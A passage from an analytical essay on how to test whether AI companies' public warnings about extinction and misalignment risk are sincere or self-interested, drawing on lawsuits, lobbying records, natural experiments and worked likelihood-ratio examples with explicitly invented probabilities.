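An antitrust suit from September might reveal more about motive. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow their development of AI. The users say this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

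These plaintiffs will want to see what the companies said to one another. On the collective-action account, companies want a common limit because none of them can safely slow down alone. Messages about how dangerous the next models might be, and how to check that everyone had slowed down, would support this account. Messages about saving money on training runs or keeping newcomers out would count against it. The suit also gives executives a good reason to stop writing to each other about slowing down, so the absence of such messages after September would be weak evidence.

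Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, filed in June 2026, is the closest thing to a legal test for a gap between public statements and private beliefs. Its ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). To prove fraud, a plaintiff usually has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. But the suit concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product. It might show whether OpenAI reassured customers despite its own evidence to the contrary, which is a separate question from what its leaders think about losing control of AI.

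### Looking for a regulatory motive

A company that exaggerates risk to win a rule should warn more as a vote approaches and less once the bill has passed or died. Researchers could test this by counting its warnings each week. But an honest executive would also talk more about risk while a bill is moving, because legislators hold hearings and journalists ask questions then. A fairer test would count only unprompted statements, such as blog posts, and compare the company with one that the bill would not affect.

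In the 2015 emails, Altman and Musk discussed a public letter calling for AI regulation, and Altman suggested holding it back until their laboratory was under way. He was thinking about how the letter would look, but no bill was pending, so he was more likely concerned with the laboratory's launch than with influencing legislation.

A better test is how a company responds when legislators redraft a rule. If the new draft moves the burden from the company to its rivals without making anyone less safe, a company that cares only about safety has no reason to change its position. But most redrafts change both who bears the burden and how safe people are. Exempting open-weight developers, for example, would spare some companies but might also leave a real danger unregulated.

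The clause in New York's RAISE Act that decides who pays for the regulator is an exception, because dividing the cost differently would not make any model safer. If one of the biggest developers covered by the act lobbied for equal shares, which would burden its smallest competitors most, an innocent explanation would be hard to find.

Outsiders can apply this test only if they can see what companies ask for. When federal agencies had not published comments on AI rules, Tran and colleagues got them through a freedom-of-information request. The federal freedom-of-information law doesn't apply to Congress, where companies make many of their most important requests.

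Proof of motive still wouldn't prove capture, because capture also requires a change in policy. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it had not changed the binding text in response. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to make their rules easier to defend in court. A company's name in the published explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company changed the rule.

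### Natural experiments

Some events change what a company stands to gain without changing the evidence about AI. If the company changes how it describes the danger at the same time, its interests are the more likely cause.

Crossing a coverage threshold is one event that could help tell the accounts apart. If the downplaying account is right, a developer should sound less worried about misalignment as it nears $500 million in revenue, where SB 53's heavier duties begin. A developer that supports the law as a barrier to entry should start asking for a lower threshold once it is safely above the current one. This is hard to test because very few companies train frontier models, and a company growing that fast is usually changing its staff, products and investors too. The clearest test would be a much larger company buying a small laboratory. Because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates,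 the laboratory would cross the threshold overnight with the same people and models.

If Anthropic fell behind and still asked for speed limits, critics could no longer say that it wants the limits to protect its lead.

Musk has been through something like this experiment. He called AI potentially the biggest near-term existential threat when he was about to fund a non-profit. In February 2023, when he had no stake in running OpenAI, he told Altman in a private text that "the fate of civilization is at stake". In 2025, when he ran a frontier company himself, he still gave a 20% chance of annihilation. His alarm persisted through two changes in his business position, as the sincere-belief account predicts. But he was trailing a rival each time, first Google and later OpenAI, so alarm about the leading company was in his interest throughout.

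The government blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 and then suspended its newest models, which provided another test of the two accounts. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) lists the suspension of Mythos 5 among the main regulatory events of that month. A company that warns for profit should warn less when warning does more harm to its business. Anthropic kept warning and asked for stricter rules. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because a federal law was becoming more likely over the same months, so the possible reward for warning rose too.

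Going public should also change what a company says. Since Anthropic listed on 19 November, its executives have had shareholders who can sue over misleading statements and a share price that reacts to gloomy ones. Eleven days later, Amodei published his proposal to limit the pace of development. A year of statements would be better evidence than a few weeks of them. Researchers should compare unprompted remarks from before and after the listing rather than rely on the prospectus, which lawyers write.

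The change of control in Congress in January 2027 will affect every company at once by making a federal safety law more likely. A company that inflates extinction risk to obtain such a law should then warn about that risk more, while a company that hides misalignment to prevent one should say less about misalignment.

Compulsory reporting could show how much companies have been withholding. In Ding's model of warnings between rival laboratories, with the invented figures used earlier, a law requiring every laboratory to publish the dangers it found would raise the advanced laboratories' share of warnings from 40% to 60%. A similar rise in practice would show that the advanced laboratories had been withholding more of what they found than the others, but not whether they had been hiding it from regulators or from each other.

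### What each account predicts

The table lists eight possible observations and what the two capture accounts and their two main alternatives predict about each. "No prediction" means that the account could be true whether or not the observation is made.

| Observation | Inflation | Downplaying | Sincere belief | Collective action | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's private estimate of extinction risk is below his public one | Expected | No prediction | Not expected | Possible, if he wants to slow rivals | None known |
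| A leader's private estimate of misalignment risk is above his public one | No prediction | Expected | Not expected | Not expected | None known |
| Founders privately voice the same fear before they have a company to protect | Not expected | No prediction | Expected | Expected | Yes, in the 2015 emails |
| A company backs a rule that binds it and exempts small rivals | Less likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Yes, Anthropic on SB 53 |
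| A company circulates a weaker bill than the one pending | Even chance | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, Anthropic's leaked draft |
| A company changes sides when a rule's costs move from its rivals to itself | Expected | Expected | Not expected | Not expected if the rule still binds everyone | No clean case |
| A company volunteers evidence of misalignment that outsiders couldn't have found | No prediction | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Yes, in Anthropic's published research |
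| A company privately presses its rivals for a common speed limit | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Expected | None known |

The private estimates in the top two rows would do most to settle the argument, but nobody has produced either. Most of the available evidence concerns Anthropic, which publishes more than its competitors and has had the most embarrassing leak. The table also shows that the sincere belief and collective action explanations differ little. A company that wants a common limit because it fears a catastrophe is sincere about the danger, so only its dealings with rivals would show which explanation fits better.

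### Weighing two facts together

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a fact if one account is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. A ratio of 1 means the fact can't help choose between the two accounts, however striking it is. Ratios are more exact than words like "likely" and "unlikely", and people who use those words tend to remember the facts that suit them.

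This example concerns a company that, like Anthropic, has backed a rule that binds it but exempts small rivals, and has later circulated a weaker bill than the one pending. The probabilities below are invented. For brevity, the example assumes that exactly one of three accounts is true and that each starts with a probability of one third.

| | Inflation | Downplaying | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|
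| Probability of backing the rule | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of circulating the weaker bill | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability of both | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Final probability of the account | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Multiplying the top two rows gives the third. Its figures add up to 0.34, and dividing each by 0.34 gives the final probabilities. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out.

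Someone who knew only that the company backed the rule would put the probability that it was sincere at 60%. Someone who knew only that it circulated the weaker bill would put sincerity at 14% and downplaying at 50%. Together, the two facts nearly cancel and leave the question open. The company is twice as likely to back the rule if it is sincere as if it is inflating the risk, but only 0.4 times as likely to circulate the weaker bill, so the combined ratio is 0.8.

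The multiplication is valid only if the facts are independent under each account. If we assume an account is true, learning that the company backed the rule must not change the chance that it later circulates the weaker bill. This assumption could easily be wrong, because an inflating company might support a mild law so that legislators will trust it when it offers its own draft. If that raised its probability of circulating the weaker bill from 0.5 to 0.8, the final probability would be 56% for the inflation account and 28% for sincere belief.

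People often break the assumption by counting one fact twice. The leaked draft led to dozens of articles and angry posts, but it is one piece of evidence. Counting it twice would lower the probability of sincere belief from 35% to 16%.

The result also depends on disputed figures. A reader who believes that Amodei never read the draft might put the chance of a sincere company making such a mistake at 0.4 instead of 0.2. Sincere belief would then be the more likely explanation, at 52%. So the argument over who approved the draft matters more than further argument over its clauses.

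A single private document could outweigh all of this, such as a memo in which the chief executive gave his directors a far lower estimate of extinction risk than his public one. Suppose investigators had a 20% chance of finding such a memo at an inflating company, and a 1% chance of finding something that looked like one at any other. Finding one would raise the probability of the inflation account from 44% to 94%. Finding nothing would lower it only to 39%, because most inflating companies would never have written such a memo. The lack of such a document in *Musk v. OpenAI* is therefore only mild evidence in Altman's favour, especially as the lawyers were looking for something else.

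### Sincere errors and self-interested truths

These tests all concern what leaders believe and why they speak, and none measures the risk itself. A regulator who obtained every private message in the industry would know which executives were honest, but would still have to find out how dangerous their models were.

The exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI* include a sincere statement that was false and a self-interested one that was true. In February 2018, as he left OpenAI's board, Musk texted his adviser Shivon Zilis that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" if he concentrated on AI at Tesla. He had no reason to mislead her, but he was wrong. That December Altman, who had every reason to promote his own company, correctly told Musk that OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital it needed.
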